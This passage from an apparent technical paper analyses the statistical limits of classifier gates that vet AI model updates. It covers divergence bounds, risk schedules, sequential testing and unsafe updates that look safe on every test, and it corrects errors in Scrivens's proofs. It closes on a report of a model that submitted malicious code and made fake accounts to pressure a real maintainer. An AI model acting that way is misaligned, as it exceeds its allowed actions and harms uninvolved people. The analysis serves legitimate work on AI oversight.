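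The choice of order makes a considerable difference. A higher order raises the exponent β, which tightens the bound at low false accept rates, but it also raises the constant C. Mironov therefore chooses the order that makes the bound smallest. For normal distributions, where D_α = αΔ²/2, setting the derivative to zero gives α = √(2 ln(1/δ))/Δ, provided this exceeds 1. The bound then becomes

TPR ≤ exp(−(√(2 ln(1/δ)) − Δ)²/2)

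Scrivens instead uses α = 1 + 2/Δ² at every false accept rate δ and calls it the optimal order. For Δ = 1 and Δ = 2, this order is optimal only when δ is about 1.1%. When δ is one in a million, it gives much looser limits than the optimal order does.

| Separation Δ | Actual best TPR at one in a million | Bound with the best order | Bound with Scrivens's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0087% | 0.012% | 0.027% |
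| 2 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 23% | 45% | 59% |

If the developer knows the divergence at only one order, a sharper bound is available. Balle, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Rényi Differential Privacy*, give the exact set of error rates that a Rényi divergence allows. In terms of a gate, the condition is

TPR^α · δ^(1−α) + (1 − TPR)^α · (1 − δ)^(1−α) ≤ e^((α−1)D_α)

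Dropping the second term, which covers rejected updates, gives the Hölder bound. This loosens the bound most when the distributions are nearly identical. At a separation of 0.06, close to the lowest that Scrivens measured on the simulated-robot benchmarks, the divergence of order 2 is 0.0036. For a false accept rate of 1%, the Hölder bound of order 2 allows a true accept rate of 10%. The exact condition allows only 1.6%, and the best gate for normal distributions reaches 1.2%.

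### A false accept rate of zero

Under absolute continuity, as the previous section explained, δ = 0 forces TPR = 0. A developer who wants a gate that accepts even a few safe updates therefore has to tolerate some chance of accepting an unsafe one.

Under absolute continuity, the true accept rate must approach zero as the false accept rate does, even if the false accept rate stays positive. The share of safe updates with a ratio above γ shrinks to zero as γ grows. If γ is large enough that this share is 0.1%, the inequality from MIT OpenCourseWare limits the true accept rate to 0.2% once δ is below 0.001/γ. The same reasoning works for any other positive limit on the true accept rate.

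Unlike the Hölder bound, this argument works even when the divergence is infinite. In the earlier example with safe density e^(−2|x|) and standard normal unsafe scores, the divergence is infinite at every order above 1, so the Hölder bound gives no limit. Yet at a false accept rate of one in a million, the best gate accepts only 0.0056% of safe updates. This is a smaller share than it accepts for normal distributions one standard deviation apart, whose divergence is finite at every finite order. When the divergence is infinite, a developer therefore needs another way to determine how fast the true accept rate falls.

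### Is the exponent optimal?

Scrivens claims that the exponent β is optimal, meaning that no bound of the form C′·δ^γ with γ > β is valid. A larger exponent would make the limit on safe updates fall faster as the gate becomes stricter. The claim is correct for the class of all pairs of distributions whose divergence of order α is at most some positive number D. However, Scrivens tries to prove it in the appendix with normal distributions, which don't attain this exponent.

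A construction with two regions of evidence proves the claim. Balle and colleagues use this kind of construction to describe the exact limits. Suppose every update produces either a green or a red result. Unsafe updates are green with probability δ, and safe updates are green with probability K·δ^β, where K = (e^((α−1)D) − 1)^(1/α). In the integral that defines the divergence, the green result contributes e^((α−1)D) − 1. The red result contributes at most 1 when δ is small enough that safe updates are green at least as often as unsafe ones. The divergence is therefore at most D, as required.

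A gate that accepts green results has a true accept rate of K·δ^β. For any γ above β and any C′, C′·δ^γ falls below K·δ^β once δ is small enough, so the proposed bound fails. For example, α = 2 and D = ln 2 give K = 1 and β = 1/2. If one in a million unsafe updates is green, then one in a thousand safe updates is green, and the Hölder bound on the true accept rate is 0.14%, slightly above the 0.1% that the gate achieves.

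This construction uses a different pair of distributions for each false accept rate, but a single pair can come arbitrarily close to the same exponent. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, with unsafe scores uniform and safe scores having density s·x^(s−1), for some s between 0 and 1. Low scores now indicate safety, so the best gate with false accept rate δ accepts scores up to δ, and its true accept rate is δ^s. The divergence of order α is finite whenever s is greater than β, so s can be arbitrarily close to β. A single pair is more relevant to a long sequence of decisions, where the same distributions may apply throughout.

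For normal distributions, by contrast, the divergence is finite at every finite order, so the Hölder bound holds with any exponent below 1. At Δ = 1, Scrivens's order of 3 gives an exponent of 2/3, while an order of 10 gives an exponent of 0.9 and a constant of about 90. At a false accept rate of 10⁻¹², the order-3 bound limits the true accept rate to 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, and the order-10 bound is much tighter at 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. The best gate reaches 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰.

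Scrivens correctly finds in the appendix that the ratio of ln TPR to ln δ approaches 1 for normal distributions, but then concludes that exponents above β would conflict with the performance of the best gate for these distributions. A limit of 1 rules out only exponents above 1.

The text of the appendix also gives the wrong constant, C = e^(Δ²/2). At Scrivens's order, D_α equals 1 + Δ²/2 and β equals 2/(2 + Δ²). Their product is exactly 1, so C = e, about 2.72, at every separation. With the appendix's formula, C would be 1.13 at Δ = 0.5, and the limit on the true accept rate at one in a million would be 0.00053%. The best gate achieves about 0.00105%, twice as much, so the inequality would be false. The ratios in Scrivens's table of numerical checks match the correct constant, e.

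Neither mistake undermines the impossibility theorem, which needs only a valid upper bound. The mistakes matter more for Scrivens's claim that the bound is nearly tight in practice. According to Scrivens, the best normal gate reaches 10% to 90% of the bound at false accept rates from one in a million to 10%. The bound is rather loose at the low end of that range. At Δ = 2 and a false accept rate of one in a million, it allows about nine times as many safe updates as any gate can accept. A developer who has good evidence that the distributions are normal should use the exact formula.

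### Ensembles and larger networks

Combining several classifiers or training a larger one on the same evidence cannot beat the best curve. Scrivens argues that an ensemble which accepts an update only when all its members accept it is itself a classifier, and that its acceptance region is the intersection of theirs. A majority vote, a weighted average or a network of any size also maps the evidence to a decision, so the Neyman–Pearson lemma covers it too. The lemma also covers a human reviewer who sees only that evidence. Choosing a member of the ensemble at random doesn't help either, since the proof allows random decisions.

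An ensemble or a larger network may still improve performance, but not beyond the best curve. Most trained classifiers fall short of that curve because they estimate the likelihood ratio badly, and a better model or more training data can close some of the gap.

The data-processing inequality implies that only new evidence can raise the curve. Dong and colleagues cite a converse by the statistician David Blackwell. If evidence A has a best curve at least as high as evidence B's at every false accept rate, then some procedure, possibly randomized, can turn A into evidence with the same safe and unsafe distributions as B.

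An ensemble can use more evidence than a single classifier if its members measure different things. Suppose two classifiers use separate scores, each normal with a separation of 1, and the scores are independent among safe updates and among unsafe ones. At a false accept rate of 1%, either classifier alone accepts 9.2% of safe updates. If each uses a false accept rate of 10% and the ensemble accepts an update only when both do, the combined false accept rate is again 1%, but the true accept rate rises to 15%. Averaging the two scores gives a separation of √2 and a true accept rate of 18%, the most that any gate can achieve with those two scores at a false accept rate of 1%.

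## The limit over a long sequence of decisions

A gate that makes one decision can pick any point on its trade-off curve. A gate that keeps making decisions has to pick a point each time, and the two conditions set by Scrivens apply to the whole sequence. With δₙ and TPRₙ as the false and true accept rates at the nth decision, they are

Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞

The finite sum is meant to limit risk, and the infinite sum to allow continued progress. Whether a gate can meet both conditions depends mainly on how strong the best evidence for safety can get.

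### What the two conditions guarantee

If every proposal were unsafe, Σδₙ would be the expected number of unsafe updates the gate accepts. A count with a finite expectation has zero probability of being infinite. The risk condition therefore ensures the gate accepts only finitely many unsafe updates, regardless of how the decisions depend on one another.

If the probabilities of accepting an unsafe update at each decision sum to at most B, the chance of accepting at least one unsafe update is also at most B. This bound is informative only when B is below 1. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (Tian and Ramdas, 2019) applies the same bound to an endless stream of statistical tests. It divides a fixed error budget among the tests, which keeps the chance of even one false discovery within the budget, however the results depend on each other.

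If the decisions are independent and no δₙ equals 1, the chance of never accepting an unsafe update is the product of all the factors 1 − δₙ. This product is positive when the sum of the δₙ is finite. Scrivens calls such a system "almost surely safe", but in probability theory that phrase means safe with probability 1. If the δₙ for many unsafe proposals are each small and sum to 1, the chance that none of the proposals passes is only about 37%.

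The progress condition, that ΣTPRₙ is infinite, works in a similar way. If the sum is finite, the gate eventually stops accepting safe updates. If it is infinite, the gate accepts safe updates forever, provided the decisions are independent and the share of safe proposals doesn't shrink toward zero. But a gate can meet the condition and still accept updates very rarely. With TPRₙ = 1/n, it accepts only about 14 in its first million decisions, even if every proposal is safe. Safe updates also count toward the condition whether or not they improve the model.

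### Power-law schedules

Call the sequence of false accept rates the schedule. Scrivens's Theorem 1 covers schedules that fall at least as fast as a power of n, and it has four premises:

1. The safe and unsafe distributions, P+ and P−, are the same at every decision.
2. P+ is absolutely continuous with respect to P−, so no evidence is exclusive to safe updates.
3. The schedule satisfies δₙ ≤ c/nᵖ for some constants c > 0 and p > 1.
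4. The Rényi divergence of P+ from P− is finite at some order α₀ above p/(p − 1).

The conclusion is that ΣTPRₙ is finite. The proof adds up the Hölder bound for single decisions:

1. Choose an order α between p/(p − 1) and α₀. The divergence at α is finite too, because it never falls as the order rises.
2. At each decision, TPRₙ ≤ C·δₙ^β, with β = (α − 1)/α and a constant C that doesn't depend on n.
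3. Substituting the schedule gives TPRₙ ≤ C·c^β/n^(pβ).
4. Since α is above p/(p − 1), the exponent pβ is above 1, and the sum of 1/n^(pβ) converges.

For example, suppose the distributions are normal with Δ = 1, the schedule is proportional to 1/n², and the total risk budget is 1. With α = 3, the proof limits the sum of true accept rates to 7.0. Even if every proposal is safe, the best gate accepts fewer than four updates in expectation over the infinite sequence.

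A gate that learns from its earlier decisions faces the same limit, because the bound applies to whatever rule it uses at each step. Learning may help the gate reach the best curve, but it doesn't change that curve.

The theorem fails without its premise about the divergence. In the earlier example with uniform unsafe scores and safe density s·x^(s−1), the best true accept rate is δ^s. With s = 0.4 and the schedule δ = 1/n², this rate falls only as 1/n^0.8, so its sum is infinite. The example satisfies the conditions of a power-law schedule and absolute continuity, but its divergence is finite only at orders below 1.67, and the theorem needs it to be finite at an order above 2.

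Scrivens also gives a proof that avoids Hölder's inequality. For a safe update, let u be the share of unsafe updates with a higher likelihood ratio. The best gate can accept this update at the nth decision only if u is at most δₙ. When δₙ = c/nᵖ, this holds for roughly the first (c/u)^(1/p) decisions. Averaging this count over safe updates bounds ΣTPRₙ. Scrivens finds this bound 13% tighter than the Hölder bound for Δ = 1 and p = 2. But the theorem as stated requires only a finite divergence at some order above 1, which the example with s = 0.4 satisfies. In the appendix, Scrivens restores the requirement that the order be large enough.

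### Schedules that fall more slowly

Some schedules have a finite sum but fall more slowly than 1/nᵖ for every p above 1. Scrivens considers one such schedule, δₙ = 1/(n ln² n) starting at n = 2, which sums to about 2.11. For normal distributions, a gate on this schedule meets both conditions.

To see why, let cₙ be the cutoff that gives the false accept rate δₙ. Every score above the cutoff has a likelihood ratio of at least e^(Δcₙ − Δ²/2), so

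TPRₙ ≥ δₙ · e^(Δcₙ − Δ²/2)

The cutoff grows roughly as √(2 ln n). For TPRₙ to exceed 1/n, the exponential factor must exceed ln² n, which equals e^(2 ln ln n). Since √(ln n) eventually outgrows any multiple of ln ln n, TPRₙ exceeds 1/n from some point on. The sum of 1/n is infinite, so the sum of the true accept rates is too.

Accepted safe updates accumulate very slowly under this schedule. With Δ = 1 and the schedule scaled down to a total budget of 1, the best gate accepts about 9 safe updates in its first million decisions and about 1.5 more in the next nine million.

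Scrivens concedes that in such cases the best classifier "can in principle satisfy both dual conditions" and attributes the gap to the Hölder-based proof. A different proof would not remove this gap, because the conclusion is false for this schedule. Scrivens's claim in the companion paper that under overlap "no classifier can satisfy both conditions simultaneously" is therefore too strong. The experiments in that paper don't support the claim either. In a test on synthetic normal data, for example, the classifiers kept a constant false accept rate, the lowest being 18.5% at Δ = 2, so their risk sums had to grow without limit. The test did not measure what the same classifiers could do with a threshold that tightens over time.

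Statisticians use some schedules that fall more slowly than power laws, although Scrivens also argues that power laws cover all schedules of practical relevance. In *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, Javanmard and Montanari (2016) build their test levels from a sequence proportional to ln n/(n·e^√(ln n)), which has a finite sum but falls more slowly than any power law with p above 1. Used directly as a gate's schedule, this sequence meets both conditions for normal distributions if Δ is at least 1/√2 (about 0.71), and only the risk condition if Δ is smaller. Javanmard and Montanari warn that a fixed schedule with a finite sum makes a discovery at later steps "very unlikely", which is consistent with the nine acceptances in a million.

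### The exact dividing line

For fixed distributions with absolute continuity, a schedule that meets both conditions exists if and only if the likelihood ratio p+(x)/p−(x) is unbounded.

Suppose first that the ratio never exceeds M. Then TPRₙ ≤ M·δₙ at every decision, and adding up gives

Σ TPRₙ ≤ M · Σ δₙ ≤ M·B

This limit holds for every schedule. With M = 5.2, as in the earlier example, a gate with a risk budget of 1 accepts at most 5.2 safe updates in expectation, however long it runs.

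Now suppose the ratio is unbounded. The gate can work through a series of blocks, each stricter and usually much longer than the one before:

1. In block k, the gate accepts evidence with a likelihood ratio above k². Its false accept rate there, dₖ, is positive because the ratio is unbounded. It is also at most 1/k², because the ratio averages 1 over unsafe updates.
2. All the accepted evidence has a ratio above k², so the true accept rate in the block is at least k²·dₖ.
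3. The block lasts for 1/(k²·dₖ) decisions, rounded up. It therefore adds at least 1/k² and at most 2/k² to the risk sum.
4. Multiplying the length of the block by its true accept rate shows that it adds at least 1 to the progress sum.

The risk sum over all blocks is at most 3.3, while the progress sum is infinite. A developer who wants a lower total risk can skip the early blocks. For example, starting at block 41 keeps the total risk to at most 5%.

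The construction works for any unbounded ratio, including when the Rényi divergence is infinite, but it quickly becomes impractical. For normal distributions with Δ = 1, block 10 takes about 60,000 decisions and block 100 takes more than 10¹⁷. The construction also requires knowing the gate's false accept rate far into the tail. In block 10, that rate is already below one in five million.

If the likelihood ratio is unbounded and the base rate is fixed, evidence can bring the probability that an update is unsafe arbitrarily close to zero, however much the safe and unsafe distributions overlap.

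Economists who study herd behavior make the same distinction. In their models, people choose one after another, each seeing a private signal and earlier choices. *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks* (2012) describes how almost everyone can settle on the wrong choice when no private signal can push a person's belief arbitrarily close to certainty. If signals can be arbitrarily strong, the group eventually learns the truth, a result that *On uniform boundedness of sequential social learning* (2019) builds on. The mechanisms differ, but both outcomes depend on rare, very strong evidence.

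### When the gate runs fresh tests

Wu and colleagues prove a version of the bounded case for gates that collect new test results on each proposal. They control the error of accepting an update that brings no improvement, and the levels they allow for this error sum to at most B over all attempts. For each attempt, they compare the actual distribution of test results with a null reference, which represents an update with no benefit.

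Their Proposition 1 assumes that, at every attempt, the likelihood ratio between the two distributions is at most a constant C and the gate's chance of accepting under the null reference is at most the level for that attempt. The chance of accepting under the actual distribution is then at most C times the level, by the same argument that gives TPR ≤ M·δ. Summing over attempts shows that the expected number of acceptances is at most C·B, so the gate almost surely stops accepting updates at some point.

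This result is broader than the M·B limit in one respect, because it allows the proposals and tests to depend on everything that has happened so far. Wu and colleagues don't conclude that every safe system must stop improving. The proposition may not cover a gate that runs longer tests over time, since C may then grow, or one that controls the overall error without levels that have a finite sum. Capping the number of observations isn't enough to bound the ratio, because even a single normally distributed measurement can have an unbounded ratio.

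A fixed number of pass/fail tests, by contrast, has finitely many possible outcomes, so under absolute continuity the ratio always has a largest value. Suppose a safe update passes each of ten independent tests with probability 99% and an unsafe one with probability 80%. A safe update is then 8.4 times as likely as an unsafe one to pass all ten, and a gate with a budget of 1 can never accept more than 8.4 safe updates in expectation.

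Any digital record of fixed length has finitely many possible values, so a gate that reads such records cannot meet both conditions if every record that a safe update can produce could also come from an unsafe one. But the largest ratio may be so high that this limit doesn't matter in practice. For 512 observations that each take one of two values, Wu and colleagues obtain C = 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴. A developer needs to know how many updates a gate can accept in a realistic number of decisions.

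### The ceiling for a finite number of decisions

Let T(δ) be the height of the best trade-off curve at false accept rate δ. Scrivens shows that over N decisions with a total risk budget B, the sum of the true accept rates is at most

N · T(B/N)

The proof needs only the shape of the curve:

1. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, TPRₙ is at most T(δₙ) at each decision.
2. The best curve bends downward, so the average of the values T(δₙ) is at most the height of the curve at the average δₙ (Jensen's inequality).
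3. The average δₙ is at most B/N, and the curve never falls as δ rises. The average true accept rate is therefore at most T(B/N), and multiplying by N gives the ceiling.

A gate reaches the ceiling exactly if it uses the best rule with a false accept rate of B/N at every decision. For normal distributions, T(B/N) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ). The table gives the expected number of accepted updates if all N proposals are safe.

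| Decisions N | Δ = 1, B = 1 | Δ = 1, B = 0.05 | Δ = 2, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.1 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 1.9 | 138 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 3.2 | 428 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | 7.6 | 2,900 |

With Δ = 1 and a budget of 1, making 10,000 times as many decisions raises the ceiling only from 9.2 to 87. A budget of 1 is also generous, because if every proposal were unsafe and the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe acceptance would be about 63%. Cutting the budget to 0.05 lowers that chance to about 5%, but the gate then accepts at most eight safe updates in a million decisions.

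The ceiling again depends on whether the likelihood ratio is bounded. With δ = B/N, it equals B·T(δ)/δ. As N grows, δ shrinks and T(δ)/δ rises toward the largest likelihood ratio, M. The ceiling therefore approaches M·B if M is finite and grows without limit otherwise.

Scrivens describes the ceiling as universal and says it grows more slowly than any power of N, in contrast to the linear growth claimed for verification gates. The formula holds for every schedule and, with the right curve, for any fixed pair of distributions, but the slow growth is specific to distributions such as the normal. In the example where the best true accept rate is δ^s, the ceiling is √(B·N) when s = 0.5, or 1,000 safe updates in a million decisions with a budget of 1.

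A gate can reach the ceiling only if the developer fixes N in advance. If the budget is split into a million equal shares, it runs out after a million decisions, and the gate has to reject every later update. A schedule designed to run forever has to hold some of the budget back, which is partly why the slow schedule accepted about 9 safe updates, compared with a ceiling of 87.

### Does progress have to be endless?

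Every deployment is finite, and Scrivens accepts that a classifier may be good enough for about 100 decisions with a generous budget. The table supports this at Δ = 2, where the gate can accept 37 of 100 safe updates.

Worthwhile improvements may eventually run out. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools while the underlying model stays fixed. It measures performance by an expected reward between 0 and 1, so total improvement cannot exceed 1. If the error bounds of the validation steps sum to at most 5%, then with 95% probability the total improvement is at least the sum of the gains that the rule for adopting updates guaranteed for each adopted update, even if the steps are not independent.

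This result also limits the number of updates. An agent that starts at 0.6 can gain at most 0.4, so if each update is guaranteed to gain at least 0.01, the agent can adopt at most 40 while the guarantees hold. Further useful updates would have to bring smaller gains, or the tasks would have to change. Cai and colleagues show that confirming smaller gains can require more and more evaluation as the reward approaches its maximum.

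Their work suggests that a finite target may be more sensible than an infinite sum, but it concerns task performance, so it doesn't show that 40 safe updates would be enough for any particular system. If every proposal is safe and useful, a gate with a risk budget of 1 needs a little over 100 proposals to accept 40 updates at Δ = 2, and more than 20,000 at Δ = 1. Whether the limit matters in practice therefore depends heavily on the separation and on the resources each proposal requires.

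### If proposals become safer

If πₙ is the base rate of unsafe updates at the nth decision and δₙ is the fraction of them the classifier accepts, the expected number of unsafe acceptances is Σπₙδₙ. A falling base rate can make this sum finite even when Σδₙ is infinite.

Suppose the base rate of unsafe updates starts at 5% and falls as 1/√n, so an unlimited number still arrive over time. Suppose also that the gate accepts proposals at random, regardless of the evidence, with a probability that starts at 10% and falls as 1/n^0.6. The expected number of unsafe acceptances over the whole sequence is about 0.05, while the gate accepts around 63 safe updates in the first million decisions. A gate that cannot tell safe updates from unsafe ones can therefore keep the actual risk bounded and still accept an unlimited number of safe updates.

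Scrivens's risk condition is sufficient for a finite expected number of unsafe acceptances, but it isn't necessary. Its advantage is that it doesn't rely on the proposer. A developer who instead relies on a falling base rate of unsafe proposals needs evidence that the rate is falling. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 proposals is unsafe, the developer would have to label about 30,000 of them correctly and find no unsafe ones.

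### If the distributions drift

Theorem 1 assumes that the safe and unsafe distributions never change, but accepting an update can change them. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), which discusses the software around a model, notes that changes to this software affect the future distribution of agent behavior.

The power-law argument survives some drift. Suppose the Rényi divergence of a fixed order α stays below the same finite limit at every decision. The Hölder bound then holds throughout with a common constant, and on the schedule c/nᵖ the sum of true accept rates converges if p(α − 1)/α > 1, or

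p > α/(α − 1)

Scrivens gives the condition as p > α, which is an algebra mistake. It matches the correct condition only at α = 2. For α = 1.5, the correct condition is p > 3, so a schedule of 1/n² satisfies Scrivens's condition even though the bound on its true accept rates has an infinite sum. Scrivens also says that the requirement becomes milder as the order α approaches 1, but the necessary p grows without limit.

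In the proposition on drift, Scrivens claims the same conclusion for every schedule with a finite sum. The proof for this general case bounds the first N terms by a quantity that grows with N, so it doesn't establish convergence. The slow schedule for normal distributions is a counterexample, because distributions that never change also satisfy the proposition's assumptions.

If the distributions move apart quickly enough, both conditions can hold even on a power-law schedule. With normal distributions and δₙ falling as 1/n², accepting half of all safe updates requires a separation of 2.3 at the tenth decision, 4.8 at the thousandth and 7.0 at the millionth. Drift toward greater overlap makes it harder for both conditions to hold. It can also undermine the block construction, which requires the same rare evidence to stay reliable over very long blocks.

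To account for changes in the distribution of user tasks, Cai and colleagues subtract the accumulated drift, measured in total variation distance, from the guaranteed improvement. They also construct a case in which a successful first update leaves the agent with no chance of generating another qualifying one, so progress can end for reasons unrelated to the gate.

### If a developer can undo an update

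Adding up false accept rates counts every unsafe acceptance as equally bad, but a developer may be able to reverse some. *SafeEvolve* (2026) describes a system that edits an agent's prompts, skills and runtime constraints, and stores each accepted edit as a separate version with the information needed to roll it back. *Code as Agent Harness* calls for research on rollback and on canary deployment (trying a change on a small part of the traffic first).

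Suppose monitoring catches 99% of accepted unsafe updates before they do serious harm, and never removes a safe one. The gate can then accept 100 times as many unsafe updates for the same expected number of lasting errors. This greatly raises the ceiling for a finite deployment, from 33 safe updates to 924 with Δ = 1, 10,000 decisions and a budget of one lasting error.

Over an endless sequence, a fixed catch rate only multiplies the risk sum by a constant, so a gate with a constant false accept rate still fails. The decision to keep an update permanently is itself a binary classification, based on evidence from before and after acceptance. If the likelihood ratio for all of that evidence is bounded and the distributions stay fixed, the M·B limit applies to the updates that the developer keeps.

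Rollback also restores only the system and may not undo the consequences of running it. If an unsafe update leaks a password or copies the model's parameters to an outside server, reinstalling the previous version doesn't retrieve them. For such harms, the relevant count is still the number of unsafe updates the gate lets through, including any later rolled back.

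## When more testing can remove the overlap

The limits described so far apply to a gate that receives the same kind of evidence at every decision. A developer can often run more tests on an update before deciding, and each test that measures something new further separates the safe and unsafe distributions. With enough independent tests, a gate can reach very low false accept rates and still accept most safe updates. But if some unsafe updates produce the same results as safe ones on every available test, further testing soon stops helping.

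### Combining independent tests

Suppose every test returns a normally distributed score, with equal spread for safe and unsafe updates and means Δ₁ standard deviations apart. Suppose also that the tests are independent among safe updates and among unsafe ones. Adding up k scores multiplies the gap between the means by k. The standard deviation of the total grows only by a factor of √k, because the random errors partly cancel. The combined separation is therefore

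Δ = kΔ₁/√k = Δ₁√k

With Δ₁ = 0.5, a single test accepts only about 0.5% of safe updates at a false accept rate of one in a thousand. Accepting half of them at a false accept rate of δ requires a combined separation of −Φ⁻¹(δ), which takes (Φ⁻¹(δ)/Δ₁)² tests. That is 39 tests for a false accept rate of one in a thousand, 91 for one in a million and 144 for one in a billion.

Each thousandfold reduction costs a little over 50 extra tests. The Chernoff–Stein lemma explains why the cost is so regular. Fix the true accept rate at any level strictly between 0 and 1, and let δₖ be the lowest false accept rate that a gate can reach with k independent tests of the same kind. Then

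−(1/k) · ln δₖ → D as k grows

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P+ from P− for one test, which is the average log-likelihood ratio over safe updates. The false accept rate therefore shrinks roughly as e^(−kD).

Blue (2024), in *Quantum Relative Entropy*, proves the lemma with the likelihood ratio test. In terms of a gate, the argument runs as follows:

1. Over k tests, the log of the combined likelihood ratio averages kD among safe updates. By the law of large numbers, it lies between k(D − η) and k(D + η) for nearly all of them once k is large, however small η is.
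2. A gate that accepts every update above k(D − η) accepts nearly all safe updates. The evidence it accepts is at least e^(k(D−η)) times as likely under P+ as under P−, so its false accept rate is at most e^(−k(D−η)).
3. No gate can do much better. Setting γ = e^(k(D+η)) in the earlier inequality TPR ≤ γδ + P+(ratio > γ) makes the last term vanish as k grows, so δ must be at least about TPR · e^(−k(D+η)).

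For normal scores, D = Δ₁²/2, or 0.125 in this example. In the long run, each extra test cuts the false accept rate by about 12%, so a thousandfold reduction takes 55 tests. The lemma gives only this long-run rate. At 91 tests, for example, e^(−kD) is about one in 87,000, but the actual false accept rate is below one in a million.

The lemma also covers pass/fail tests. In the earlier example with pass rates of 99% and 80%, D = 0.18. A safe update is 8.4 times as likely as an unsafe one to pass all ten of ten such tests, and about 1.8 billion times as likely to pass all of a hundred.

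### Testing more as decisions accumulate

A gate that runs more tests over time can keep total risk bounded and still accept improvements indefinitely. This doesn't contradict Scrivens's theorem, which assumes that the distributions of evidence never change.

Suppose the false accept rate at the nth decision is 1/n², so that the rates sum to about 1.64. With Δ₁ = 0.5, accepting half of all safe updates takes 22 tests at the tenth decision, 91 at the thousandth and 198 at the millionth. Lowering that sum to 0.05 raises the last figure only to about 225. The number of tests per decision grows in proportion to the logarithm of n, so running enough tests is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Finding hundreds of independent tests is much harder.

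### Stopping early

A gate can run more tests on some updates than on others. Abraham Wald developed a sequential test during the Second World War for industrial quality control, where inspecting an item could be expensive. A gate using this test keeps a running likelihood ratio and multiplies it by the likelihood ratio for each new result. It accepts the update if the running ratio reaches an upper limit, rejects it if the ratio falls to a lower limit, and otherwise runs another test.

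The limits are approximately TPR/δ and (1 − TPR)/(1 − δ), where TPR is the true accept rate the developer wants and δ is the false accept rate the developer wants. For a TPR of 90% and a δ of one in a million, the limits are 900,000 and 0.1. Everything the gate accepts is then at least 900,000 times as likely to come from a safe update as from an unsafe one, so the actual false accept rate cannot exceed the actual true accept rate divided by 900,000.

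With Δ₁ = 0.5, each test raises the log of the ratio by 0.125 on average for a safe update and lowers it by the same amount for an unsafe one. About 90% of safe updates finish near ln 900,000 = 13.7 and the rest near ln 0.1 = −2.3, for an average of 12.1. Safe updates therefore need an average of 12.1 / 0.125 ≈ 97 tests. Nearly all unsafe updates finish near −2.3, after an average of about 18 tests.

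| False accept rate | Tests if the number is fixed | Average for a safe update with Wald's test | Average for an unsafe update with Wald's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 77 | 47 | 18 |
| One in a million | 146 | 97 | 18 |
| One in a billion | 212 | 147 | 18 |

All rows assume a true accept rate of 90%. The averages ignore the small amount by which the ratio overshoots a limit on the last test. At a false accept rate of one in a million, stopping early reduces the average number of tests by about a third for safe updates and seven eighths for unsafe ones. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other procedure with error rates at least as low needs fewer tests on average, for either kind of update.

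The saving depends on using the right limits. If a developer planned 146 tests but checked the total after each one and accepted the update as soon as the total looked good enough for a test of that length, every unsafe update would get many chances to pass. Wald's upper limit prevents this because an unsafe update's ratio has at most a one in 900,000 chance of ever reaching 900,000, however long testing continues. The e-values in the next section rely on the same property.

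### Tests that share an error

The independence assumption is hard to meet because unsafe updates differ from one another. An unsafe update that has passed ten tests is more likely than a typical one to pass the eleventh.

Suppose every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ among safe updates and the same correlation among unsafe ones. The separation from k tests is then

Δ = Δ₁ · √(k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ))

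When tests are correlated, the separation between safe and unsafe updates never exceeds Δ₁/√ρ, where Δ₁ is the separation from a single test and ρ is the correlation between tests. With Δ₁ = 0.5 and a correlation of only 0.1, the limit is 1.58. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, a classifier using 39 tests then accepts 4.8% of safe updates, compared with half if the tests were independent. An unlimited number of tests would raise this to only 6.6%.

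Some kinds of dependence are less harmful. MIT OpenCourseWare notes that the lemma extends to ergodic sequences, in which long-run averages settle at the same value for every update with the same label. The exponent is then the long-run divergence per test. An error shared by all of an update's tests breaks this condition because it never averages out.

### A blind spot shared by every test

Suppose a share ε of unsafe updates produces exactly the evidence that safe updates do, on every test the developer has. Call these updates disguised. If q(x) describes the evidence from the other unsafe updates, then

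p−(x) = ε · p+(x) + (1 − ε) · q(x)

The gate must accept disguised updates at the same rate as safe ones, because it has nothing to tell them apart by. They alone contribute ε · TPR to the false accept rate, so δ ≥ ε · TPR, or

TPR ≤ δ/ε

Running more tests on each update adds results to x but doesn't change the argument. The likelihood ratio still cannot exceed 1/ε, so the earlier limit for bounded ratios applies to a sequence of decisions. With ε = 1%, the true accept rates sum to at most 100 for a risk budget of 1, and at most 5 for a budget of 0.05.

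A small blind spot can cancel most of the benefit of a large test suite. With 91 independent tests, a gate can accept half of all safe updates at a false accept rate of one in a million. If 1% of unsafe updates are disguised, a gate with that false accept rate can accept at most 0.01% of safe updates, however many tests it uses. A gate set to accept half of the safe updates would then have a false accept rate of 0.59% after 39 tests and 0.50% after 91, and more tests cannot lower it below 0.50%.

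If 5% of proposed updates are unsafe and 1% of those look safe on every test, an update that passes every test still has about a one in 1,900 chance of being unsafe. A developer might accept that risk for a single release, but probably not for thousands of them.

The limit is permanent only if the disguised updates match safe ones exactly. If they differ even slightly, more testing can overcome it, although it takes a lot of testing. For example, if the disguised updates differ from safe ones by 0.05 standard deviations per test, compared with 0.5 for other unsafe updates, about 5,500 tests bring the false accept rate down to one in a million while the gate accepts half of all safe updates.

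Estimating ε is difficult because a developer who uses the existing tests to find examples of unsafe updates will find no disguised ones, and may conclude that the tests catch everything. The examples have to come from another source, such as incidents in real use or updates the developer has deliberately made unsafe.

### Stated judgment and conduct: the Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a cybersecurity challenge with internet access. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that the model submitted malicious code to a software project run by a real person and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic (2026) reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* that the model took unsanctioned actions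 in nine of the 43 test runs.

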